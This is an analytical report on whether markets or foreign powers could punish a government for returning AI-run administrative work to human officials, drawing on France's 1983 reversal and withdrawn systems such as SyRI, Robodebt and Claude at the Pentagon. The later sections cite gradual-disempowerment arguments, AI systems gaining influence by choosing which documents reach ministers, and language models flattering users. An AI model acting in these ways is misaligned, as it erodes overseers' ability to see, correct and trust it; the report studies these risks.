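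Stricter import limits carried a larger risk of retaliation. If French exports are rounded to 50 billion francs a month, sales to other European countries came to about 360 billion a year. Had retaliation cut those sales by a tenth, France would have lost 36 billion francs a year and the jobs that depended on them. French companies also hoped to sell more abroad as Europe recovered. Import limits were a useful threat in the talks with West Germany, but they would have hurt France most if its partners had refused to give way and France had then imposed them.

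Tighter exchange controls could not have filled the gap. Controls were already at their strictest in March 1983, and barring foreigners from selling their francs would have frightened off the lenders France needed.

### A slower start

Muet, who later advised the Socialist prime minister Lionel Jospin, says an economist who ignored politics would recommend a small, temporary stimulus in 1981 and 1982, with the permanent reforms spread over the president's whole term. The government could then have reduced demand more easily when the trade deficit grew.

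But Muet does not think the Socialists could have done this. He says that governments rarely carry out reforms they postpone beyond their first years, and that the left could not return after more than two decades in opposition just to fight inflation and external deficits, as Barre had. His argument is persuasive for the retirement age and the wealth tax, which the Socialists had clearly promised. It is weaker for the speed of the increases in benefits and public jobs, which ministers could have spread over three or four years without breaking a pledge. Jospin and his colleagues had studied the experience of 1981 closely, and when he became prime minister in 1997, he presented a programme that he meant to carry out without pausing or retreating.

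Lombard (1995), in *A Re-examination of the Reasons for the Failure of Keynesian Expansionary Policies*, asks whether the French failure discredits such policies in general or only the way France carried them out. The comparison with Chirac's stimulus suggests that the execution was mainly at fault. The Mauroy government might have survived an overvalued currency, permanent spending or a mistaken forecast of world growth alone, but it combined all three.

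### What was possible, and the price of staying

Traders and foreign lenders could prevent France from keeping the expansion, the old exchange rate and open trade together. They could not have forced it to repeal the fifth week of holiday or sell its nationalised companies, and it did neither under Mauroy. France also had some choice over its currency. A heavy devaluation in June 1981 was feasible, and a planned exit from the European Monetary System in the summer of 1983 probably was too. Floating the franc in March 1983 was also possible but far more dangerous, because the reserves were borrowed and traders were already selling francs.

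No choice of exchange rate would have solved French industry's problems quickly. Phenomenal World argues that Mitterrand's programme failed more because of uncompetitive companies than because of globalisation, since the state kept covering their losses while shoppers bought foreign goods. That is too sweeping as an explanation for the crisis of 1982, much of which was caused by recession abroad and the strong dollar. But it does explain why a cheaper franc could only have given France time to invest. New factories take years to build, and the country had to keep paying for imports in the meantime.

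France could still devalue within the EMS, and did so in April 1986 under Chirac, but both left and right now treated devaluation as something to avoid. Lombard (1994) blames France's persistent unemployment mainly on slow growth caused by restrictive policies, which governments used to reduce inflation and defend the franc. His figures show that between 1979 and 1987 unemployment rose from 5.9 to 10.5 per cent in France, from 3.2 to 6.2 per cent in West Germany, and only from 5.8 to 6.1 per cent in the United States.

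The EMS cannot explain the whole increase in unemployment. French unemployment had already more than doubled between 1973 and 1979, mostly while the franc was floating, and France would have had to reduce inflation of 14 per cent under any exchange-rate system. But the gap between French and German unemployment widened from 2.7 percentage points in 1979 to 4.3 in 1987, probably in part because France held down demand to keep the franc close to the mark.

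## Whether outside pressure could punish a government for removing AI from its administration

Investors, suppliers and foreign governments could make it expensive for a government to take benefit claims, building permits and tax assessments away from AI systems and give them back to officials. But they could not act as quickly or as forcefully as the people who sold francs in March 1983. The larger obstacle would probably be domestic, because a government that had dismissed the officials who used to do the work might be unable to go back even if nobody abroad objected.

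### The argument from competition between states

The case for expecting outside pressure draws mostly on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that economies and states have served people's interests because they needed people to run them, and that this will change once AI does the work better or more cheaply. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes the political outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear as an effective state run by AI, with little democratic participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* also quotes *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article in International Studies Quarterly by Morgan MacInnes and others on how competitive pressure and technology shape states' internal structure.

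Suppose one country goes back to human officials while its neighbour keeps AI. A building permit now takes six months instead of two weeks, and the tax office catches fewer mistakes. Companies put their new factories in the neighbouring country, tax revenue falls, and the government has less to spend, including on defence. Eventually ministers restore the AI systems, whatever voters told them to do, even though nobody has threatened the country.

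There is some historical support for the idea that outside pressure could punish a government for removing AI. *Technological Change and the International System* finds, from two hundred years of evidence, that countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. Governments promoted adoption partly because they feared foreign competition. But this evidence is about adoption, and a government that rushed to buy AI might still lose little by later removing it from some of its offices.

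*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) makes a similar argument mathematically for a single organisation. In its model, managers give each task to whichever person or AI system costs less, including the expected cost of mistakes. Once AI is cheaper, the task never goes back to a person as long as human costs and the organisation's rules stay the same. Suppose an official costs 40 euros per case, while an AI system costs 5 euros plus a 1 in 100 chance of a serious mistake that costs 2,000 euros. The AI system's expected cost is then 25 euros, so it gets the task. If voters decide that such a mistake is as bad as losing 4,000 euros, the expected cost rises to 45 euros and the official is the better choice. In this model, managers would not go back to officials by themselves, but a new law or a new view of the risks could change the result.

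Other writers discuss automation across whole economies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that automated labour could become the source of a country's competitiveness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which countries that keep to an agreement limiting automation see their economies shrink as automated competitors dominate world trade. But a government could take AI out of its benefits offices and leave it in every factory and bank. The country's only losses would then come from slower or more expensive administration.

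A Dutch plan gives a rough idea of the sums. In October 2026 the government announced that it would cut 25,000 civil service posts, about 15 per cent of the total, and save 3.5 billion euros a year from 2035 (The Straits Times, *Can AI replace government jobs?*, 2026). That is about 0.3 per cent of Dutch GDP, while the French expansion cost 1.7 per cent of GDP over two years. AI accounts for only part of the Dutch savings. *Van der Burg plans to use more AI* (Darroch, 2026) also lists standardised IT systems and fewer advisory bodies. *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the government also wants to save 900 million euros a year by 2027, but will present its AI plans only early that year. Most of the first savings must therefore come from other measures.

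The AI tools that officials already use save less. In a ten-month French trial, an AI assistant cut the time staff spent on writing by about 12 per cent and on summarising documents by 16 per cent. A US State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week, or 5 per cent of a 40-hour week (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). *AI in Government*, an essay on the Trump administration's automation drive, finds few successes and little money saved. More capable systems will save more, so a government that gives them up will lose more.

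*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply to Kulveit and colleagues, doubts that competition is strong enough to disempower everyone, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and their repeated dealings give each a reason to keep an agreement. It adds that a gradual problem gives governments time to respond. This is more reassuring for the United States and China than for the Netherlands, which has little influence over what they agree. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out organised resistance and assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. Governments already differ, with the Dutch cutting posts while the French government says it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants.

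None of these writers compares a return to human officials with the French reversal of 1983. The table matches the main sources of pressure on France with their nearest counterparts for a government removing AI from its administration.

| | France, 1981–1983 | A government removing AI | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something that can leave at once | Money in francs | Money in government bonds; companies, but slowly | Weak |
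| A public price that records it | Exchange rate | Bond yields | Partial |
| A defence that runs out | Foreign exchange reserves | Trained officials | Partial |
| Outside partners who set terms | EMS members, mainly West Germany | Foreign suppliers of AI and computing | Weak |
| Insiders who turn the threat into policy | Advisers to Mitterrand, Mauroy and Delors | Officials who rely on AI | Close |

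### Companies, investors and bond yields

Foreign holders of francs could sell them within minutes, but a company that dislikes slow permits needs years to move, because it has to find a new site, hire people and sell or close what it already has. Its choice of location also depends on wages, taxes, energy prices and customers. A country with poor administration would lose companies mainly because new ones chose to build elsewhere, and this would show up only gradually in the investment figures.

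Investors can sell government bonds as quickly as francs. When they do, bond prices fall and the yield, the return a new buyer gets, visibly rises. In September 2022, British ministers announced tax cuts worth about 45 billion pounds a year without showing how they would pay for them. Yields jumped within days, the Bank of England had to buy bonds to calm the market, and the government dropped most of the cuts within a month.

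Those tax cuts came to nearly 2 per cent of British GDP, about six times the share of GDP that the whole Dutch plan would save. Bond yields also respond to inflation, central bank decisions and the rest of the budget, so traders would have trouble picking out the effect of a return to human officials. The Netherlands uses the euro, so it has no currency of its own that anyone could force it to devalue.

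Administrative figures, such as waiting times, might make AI look better than it is. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. These states may make fewer mistakes, but the data are equally consistent with their handling more mistakes internally. If so, voters would see the queues after a return to human officials without having seen many of the errors that AI had made.

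### Trained officials as a reserve

A government removing AI needs people who know how to assess a disability claim or check a company's accounts, much as the Bank of France needed dollars and marks to hold the exchange rate. Speculators cannot reduce the supply of skilled officials by selling assets, but people outside the government can use up those officials' time by giving them more work.

In a study published in August 2026, Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and colleagues documented 84 cases in 11 countries of "agentic flooding", a surge of complaints, court claims and other requests that people produce with AI. In most cases, people used chatbots to draft polished, legal-sounding text. If a government removes AI from its own offices, its citizens will still have it. If an office can decide 10,000 appeals a month and chatbots raise the number it receives from 9,000 to 12,000,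 its backlog grows by 2,000 every month. Charging a fee would reduce the number of appeals but, as Schmitz and colleagues warn, could also shut out people with genuine claims.

This pressure is real, but most of it comes from the country's own residents and businesses rather than from foreign investors. It builds over months, which gives the government some time to simplify its rules or hire more people. However, a government cannot get experienced caseworkers as quickly as France could borrow billions of dollars from banks.

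### Suppliers of models and computing

Unlike France, which needed the agreement of every EMS member to devalue the franc, a government can stop using an AI system without anyone else's agreement, although it may have to pay for the rest of the contract.

A supplier has more power over a government that also depends on it for other services. The company that provides an AI system may also store tax records or run the government's email, and could charge more for those services if it lost the AI contract. The Straits Times reports that Britain's reliance on American cloud companies is alarming its politicians, and that the health service's 330 million pound contract with Palantir, an American data company, has become increasingly contentious. The Dutch government says it will favour domestic and European suppliers. That could reduce its dependence on American companies, but few of the most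 advanced models come from Europe.

The government may also need the supplier's help to remove an AI system. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) notes that public institutions often lack the technical knowledge and infrastructure to use these systems well, while private companies have both. After several years, only the supplier may know exactly how its system applies the rules. Officials taking over would need readable records of past decisions and an explanation of how the system reached them. A government can insist on this when it signs the contract, but it has much less bargaining power once it wants to leave.

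Some suppliers may have little reason to punish a government for dropping their AI. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) warns that a government can come to depend on a single system that is worth little to the company providing it. But such a company might also withdraw the product before the government had retrained its officials.

The supplier's home government is a closer counterpart to West Germany. If a European state replaced American AI systems with European ones, the United States could call this discrimination and threaten tariffs. It would have a weaker case against a state that gave the systems' decisions back to people, regardless of which company had made the AI.

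### Officials and advisers who rely on AI

Mitterrand's advisers used the trade deficit and the falling reserves to argue that France had no choice. Officials who wanted to keep AI could argue the same way from figures such as the cost and time per decision.

They could also argue, as some politicians already do, that regulating AI would make their country fall behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes this fear as a powerful argument against regulation and quotes the US senator Ted Cruz, who said that America should beat China through innovation and not burden its developers with "European-style regulations". According to *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), people can portray slowing down as geopolitical weakness, which makes staff cuts and dependence on outside companies easier to justify. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) quotes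 the political economist Susan Strange, who wrote that markets had become masters over governments on many crucial issues. A minister who believed this might abandon a return to human officials before any investor reacted.

AI systems could also influence the advice that ministers receive. Niu compares them with the palace eunuchs of Tang China, whom emperors used to carry urgent military orders after a rebellion in the eighth century. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports reached the emperor first, and by one traditional account became more powerful than the chancellor. Niu argues that systems that select documents and draft recommendations can gain similar influence while ministers keep the formal right to decide. Approving a polished draft takes much less effort than checking the records behind it.

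This influence might not protect AI. Niu also cites research showing that language models tend to agree with their users, so a minister who wanted to remove a system might get a well-written memo supporting the decision. People whose jobs depend on AI would defend it more reliably. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI companies, their employees and other businesses that need the systems to keep spreading. Senior officials who had built their careers on automation could easily join it.

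Insiders of this kind already exist, and they would not need a real threat from abroad if they could persuade ministers to expect one. But ministers would face no obvious deadline. Mitterrand had to decide within days in March 1983 because the Bank of France was spending its reserves. If waiting times grew by a week each year, ministers could keep putting off the decision.

### Why a currency bet works faster

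Speculators who sold francs in the week before the March 1983 realignment could gain up to 8.2 per cent, because the Bank of France was still buying francs at close to the old price. Their sales also helped bring about the devaluation.

An invented example shows how much slower the losses from worse administration would be. An investor owns shares worth 10 million euros and expects them to earn 500,000 euros in the coming year, with profits growing by 2 per cent a year after that. The government returns decisions to officials, and slower permits reduce that growth to 1.95 per cent. A year later, the investor's annual profits are 250 euros lower than they would have been, and after ten years they are about 3,000 euros lower.

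Investors look ahead, so the share price would fall when the news came out rather than ten years later. An investor who wants a return of 7 per cent a year would pay 20 times the coming year's profit for shares whose profits grow by 2 per cent a year, and 19.8 times if they grow by 1.95 per cent. The shares would lose about 1 per cent, or 100,000 euros in this example. Anyone who sold beforehand would avoid the loss, but investors who sold afterwards would gain nothing, because no central bank would be buying shares at the old price. Selling shares also does not make permits any slower, so the price would fall once and then settle.

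If the government replaced AI with 20,000 officials at 100,000 euros each, it would spend 2 billion euros a year, or 0.2 per cent of GDP in an economy of 1,000 billion euros. It could raise a tax or cut other spending to pay for them, and it would have time to find out which decisions the officials handled badly.

Small yearly losses can still add up. If the return to human officials reduced annual growth from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, the economy would be about 14 per cent smaller after thirty years than it would otherwise have been. This is ten times the effect in the first example, and far more than today's office tools could justify. But if AI administration ever became that valuable, Kulveit and colleagues would be right to expect strong pressure to restore it. The pressure would come from voters comparing their country with its neighbours, and would take several elections to build.

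### When investors expect something worse

Outside pressure could come much faster if investors saw the removal of AI as a sign of other policies to come. French long-term interest rates peaked around the 1981 presidential election, before the Socialists had spent anything. A government that broke its contracts with foreign technology companies, or hired thousands of officials on borrowed money, might alarm investors in the same way.

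Suppose investors see a 10 per cent chance that the government will borrow heavily, which would cut the price of its long-term bonds by a tenth. The price already reflects an expected loss of 1 per cent. The government then announces that it will remove AI, and investors raise the chance to 30 per cent. The expected loss rises to 3 per cent, so the bonds lose about 2 per cent of their value, perhaps within an hour. The price would fall even if AI administration were worthless, because investors are reacting to the higher chance of heavy borrowing.

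The invented country with 20,000 new officials might borrow 100 billion euros a year, partly to replace old debt. If investors demanded an extra half percentage point of interest on each year's borrowing, the government would pay 500 million euros more in the first year. In the fifth year it would pay an extra 2.5 billion, more than the officials cost. The extra interest would widen the budget deficit, which would make the original fear look more reasonable.

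A government can reduce this risk by saying in advance what the change will cost, how it will pay, and what compensation suppliers will get. Investors should worry less about a return to human officials after a court ruling or a serious error, because they can see a specific reason for it. If the government also planned a large expansion of spending that it could not pay for, investors might well sell its bonds whether or not it kept AI in the benefits office.

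### A state that no longer has the officials

France had one advantage over a government that has replaced its staff with AI, because it still had the civil servants who paid benefits, ran the exchange controls and enforced price freezes. When Stasse suggested leaving the EMS in July 1983, the Treasury and the Bank of France knew how to do it.

The United States is cutting its civil service while its agencies adopt AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) reports 3,611 uses of AI in federal agencies, 445 of them classed as "high-impact", and large staff cuts over the same two years. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a person involved in AI tasks was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. He wanted AI agents to do the work with minimal access rights and report back. Rojas was speaking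 only for his own department, and a customs official has said that people should stay involved.

In the Netherlands, some ministries, inspectorates and agencies could lose up to 60 per cent of their staff. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, points out that the Dutch government hired more staff after earlier job cuts. Its workforce grew by 41 per cent between 2018 and 2025, so job cuts are not always permanent. But those recruits joined offices where experienced colleagues could teach them.

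*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people relearn a skill at a rate that depends on how much of it they still have. In this model, a society that has lost almost all of the skill recovers very slowly. After ten years of leaving a task to AI, it could need centuries of practice.

The same effect appears on a smaller scale in an agency that once had 1,000 officials. Suppose that every four experienced officials can train one recruit a year, and nobody leaves. An agency that still has 400 officials gets back to 1,000 in just over four years. One with only ten left needs about 21 years. Both would take longer at the Dutch government's actual hiring pace.

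The estimate of centuries is much too pessimistic for most government work. A country can rehire retired officials, recruit from abroad and use written manuals. It could also use AI to train people without letting it decide cases. The model applies better to knowledge that officials never wrote down, such as which kinds of tax return deserve a second look.

Staff losses and dependence on AI can also reinforce each other. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes this cycle in an imagined 2049, when institutions with less human capacity hand over more decisions and then lose still more capacity. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) finds a reason for this in ordinary politics. AI quickly allows a government to do more, while legal safeguards and independent oversight take much longer to set up. Pressure to cut costs or delays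 can therefore lead a government to use more AI than it can properly control, and the change may be hard to undo once the pressure passes.

A government that wanted to be able to remove AI later would have to pay some officials to do work that AI could do more cheaply. *The enrichment paradox* recommends regular practice, like fire drills, and warns that people lose the most skill when AI is perfectly reliable, because they never need to step in. *A Moral Agency Framework* argues that a public service needs enough employees to cope with crises and staff turnover without losing its knowledge. At the training rate in the earlier example, an agency that kept 100 officials deciding real cases could return to 1,000 in about ten years, half the time it would need if it had kept only ten officials.

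## What happened when governments withdrew automated systems

Governments have withdrawn dozens of automated systems from public services. In the best-documented cases, there is no sign that investors or foreign governments punished them for it. Some suppliers went to court, but the longest resistance came from ministers and officials who wanted to keep the systems running.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

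*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a survey for the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, found 61 systems that helped or replaced human decision-making and that public bodies had paused or cancelled. Of these, 33 were in North America, ten in Britain, 11 elsewhere in Europe, and seven in Australia and New Zealand. Between February and September 2020, the team asked researchers and campaigners for examples and searched news reports and government documents. There were probably many more withdrawals, since few governments published a register of the systems they used.

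Just over half of the 61 were in policing and the courts, and 12 concerned fraud in welfare benefits. Public bodies had put 31 into use before stopping them. They dropped another nine after a trial and three during development. The remaining 18 were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, and some of the places that imposed them may never have used the technology.

The study also counted the reasons for each cancellation. One system could have several.

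| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The supplier stopped offering the system | 3 |
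| Other | 5 |

Nearly all of this pressure was domestic, and all of it favoured withdrawal. But Redden and colleagues studied why governments cancelled their systems and did not set out to record what happened to those governments afterwards. They also could count only withdrawals that took place. If investors had frightened twenty other governments into keeping their systems, they would still have counted 61 cancellations and found no evidence of the investors' influence.

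In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM and a call-centre company to automate applications for food stamps, health insurance and other benefits. The governor cancelled it in October 2009 after complaints about long waits, lost documents and wrongful refusals. The state and IBM then sued each other, and the Indiana Supreme Court eventually sided with the state. The long dispute made leaving the contract expensive, but IBM could not force Indiana to take the system back.

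Michigan is a clearer example of officials taking decisions back. In 2013 its unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud within two years. The agency stopped using it for automated fraud decisions in September 2015, apparently because of a lawsuit and pressure from the federal government, which was the only outside government involved. In 2017 the state legislature required these decisions to be made by people.

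### SyRI in the Netherlands

The Dutch government introduced SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) in 2014 to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The system combined personal data from different public bodies and flagged people for possible investigation. Officials then decided what to do about them.

Jacobson (2020) reports in *Dutch anti-fraud system violates human rights, court rules* that privacy groups, the country's largest trade union federation and several citizens sued the Dutch government over SyRI. Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, filed a brief in their support, warning of the threat to the rights of the poorest (American Society of International Law). The case began in 2018, and the judges ruled on 5 February 2020, nearly six years after SyRI's introduction.

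The Hague District Court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The government had a real interest in catching fraud, but the judges did not think it strong enough to justify the intrusion, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*.

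The government did not appeal. It had no urgent need for a replacement because benefits offices could still investigate fraud by other means. But the Dutch state did not give up the system's aim, and in 2024 parliament passed a wider law on data sharing between public bodies, which critics called "Super SyRI".

Nobody seems to have published the cost of ending SyRI. It was probably small, because the government had used the system in only a few municipal projects. The state itself opposed withdrawal, defending SyRI in court for two years, but there are no reports of investors or foreign governments objecting. Nobody could have traced a small rise in Dutch borrowing costs to SyRI, because the Covid pandemic disrupted bond markets a few weeks later.

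### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's welfare agency used Robodebt, officially the Online Compliance Intervention, to look for overpaid benefits. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns 26,000 Australian dollars between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. The system averages her income over 26 fortnights and assigns her 1,000 dollars for each one, including those when she truthfully reported nothing. The agency then demands money back, and she has to prove that she does not owe it.

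The government raised 1.7 billion dollars in debts against 443,000 people, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. That is an average of about 3,800 dollars each. The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023) dates the unlawful debts from 2015 to 2019. Redden and colleagues report that the system ran for nearly four years, while reviews, press reports and campaigners repeatedly pointed out the errors.

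Legal challenges finally stopped Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme. Victoria Legal Aid brought test cases in the Federal Court in 2019, and in November the government conceded that it could not base a debt on averaged income alone. From then on officials needed other evidence, such as payslips.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later investigated how the system had lasted so long. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents (Tasmanian Times, *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, 2023). One of its main findings was that people in government knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law (Schneider, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was struck by how far officials had gone "to oblige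 ministers on a quest for savings" (quoted in Mortgage Business).

This is the best evidence that the resistance to ending Robodebt came from inside the state. Ministers had promised savings, and officials who questioned the income averaging would have put those savings at risk. If foreign investors or suppliers had pressed the government to keep the scheme, so many documents would probably contain some sign of it.

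Most of the expense came from running the system, not from ending it. In 2021 a court approved a settlement worth 1.8 billion dollars, mainly refunds and cancelled debts. The additional compensation was small, and more than half of the recipients got less than 300 dollars. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars. It also had to pay for administration, expert advice and several inquiries. It gave up its projected savings, but the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that these had never been realistic.

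### The US government and Anthropic

The largest recent case began as a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, barred its government customers from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. The company refused the day before.

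President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (Fortune, 2026), but gave departments that already relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for businesses linked to foreign adversaries. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

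The Pentagon could not switch at once. Claude was part of Maven, Palantir's intelligence analysis system, which the military was using in operations against Iran. McNamee reports that the military kept using it while waiting for a replacement. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The withdrawal took just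 over seven months, about a month longer than the deadline allowed.

Other AI companies took over the work. OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. According to Scientific American, OpenAI soon added surveillance limits to the deal like those Anthropic had wanted, after its staff and the public protested. At the end of August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its general AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

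Nobody has published a total cost. Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and was unlikely to say otherwise. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on the Pentagon's portal, such as the lack of tools for building AI agents, so the difference does not measure the effect of losing Claude.

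Business pressure almost entirely favoured the government. Some military contractors were already cutting ties with Anthropic by 6 March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), and rivals were eager for the contracts. Anthropic sued, but it also offered to help make the transition smooth. There are no reports of allied governments objecting or of investors selling American bonds because of the dispute.

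The presidential order that every agency stop using Claude failed, at least in part, because of an American court. Civilian agencies had begun to drop Claude, and the government's central purchasing agency, the GSA, had removed it from its AI platform and its list of approved products. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, permanently blocked the order and the wider blacklisting as unlawful retaliation. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. By mid-September, civilian agencies could get Claude for a dollar per user, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026).

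On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the military considered necessary. Morse (2026) wrote in late November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case.

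Suppliers may still charge the government more later because of how it treated Anthropic, even if no one announces a penalty. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that seventeen former national security officials warned that the ruling threatened every defence contractor. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, an association of technology companies, also sees more uncertainty for contractors. Suppose a company has to spend 50 million dollars adapting a model to classified networks, and sees a one in ten chance that the Pentagon will expel it before it earns any of the money back. It would want at least 5 million dollars more for the contract.

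### How much the lack of reported penalties proves

The table sets out who wanted each system gone and who tried to keep it.

| | For withdrawal | Against withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana's benefits system | Applicants, then the governor | IBM |
| MiDAS in Michigan | People accused of fraud, the federal government | The state agency, at first |
| SyRI | Campaigners, a union federation, judges | The Dutch government |
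| Robodebt | Benefit recipients and their lawyers | Ministers and officials |
| Claude in US agencies | The president and the Pentagon | Anthropic; a federal judge, in part |

There are no reports that investors or a foreign government penalised the withdrawal in any of these cases. A tariff threat or a lawsuit is hard to hide, and journalists followed Robodebt and the Anthropic dispute closely, so open retaliation from abroad probably did not happen. But a slightly higher interest rate, a more expensive contract or a company's decision to build a factory elsewhere could easily have escaped notice.

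Most of these withdrawals were also too small to interest investors. The debts Robodebt raised over its lifetime totalled less than 0.1 per cent of one year's Australian GDP, a far smaller share than the French expansion. Bond traders had no reason to react when Robodebt ended, so their lack of reaction does not show how they would treat a government that removed AI from its tax, benefits and permit offices all at once.

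The United States is a poor guide for smaller countries because Anthropic and its main American rivals are based there, and its government is one of their most valuable customers. A Dutch or Australian government that expelled an American supplier would have less bargaining power.

The older systems were much simpler than current AI. Robodebt relied on averaging that anyone could do with a calculator. SyRI produced leads for human investigators, who still had their jobs when it ended. Michigan could return fraud decisions to people because its agency still had staff who handled claims. In about half of the 61 cases, the public body had never got beyond a trial or had banned a technology in advance, so it had little to replace.

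The Pentagon had relied heavily on Claude, a modern system, but replaced it with other AI models. Michael said that depending on a single model had been a mistake, and his remedy was to buy several. Giving Maven's work back to human analysts would have been a much harder test of reversal, because the Pentagon would have had to find and train them. Its staff were instead moving toward more use of AI. During the same months, one official who spoke to Vincent was refusing to look at any work the team had not run through AI at least once.
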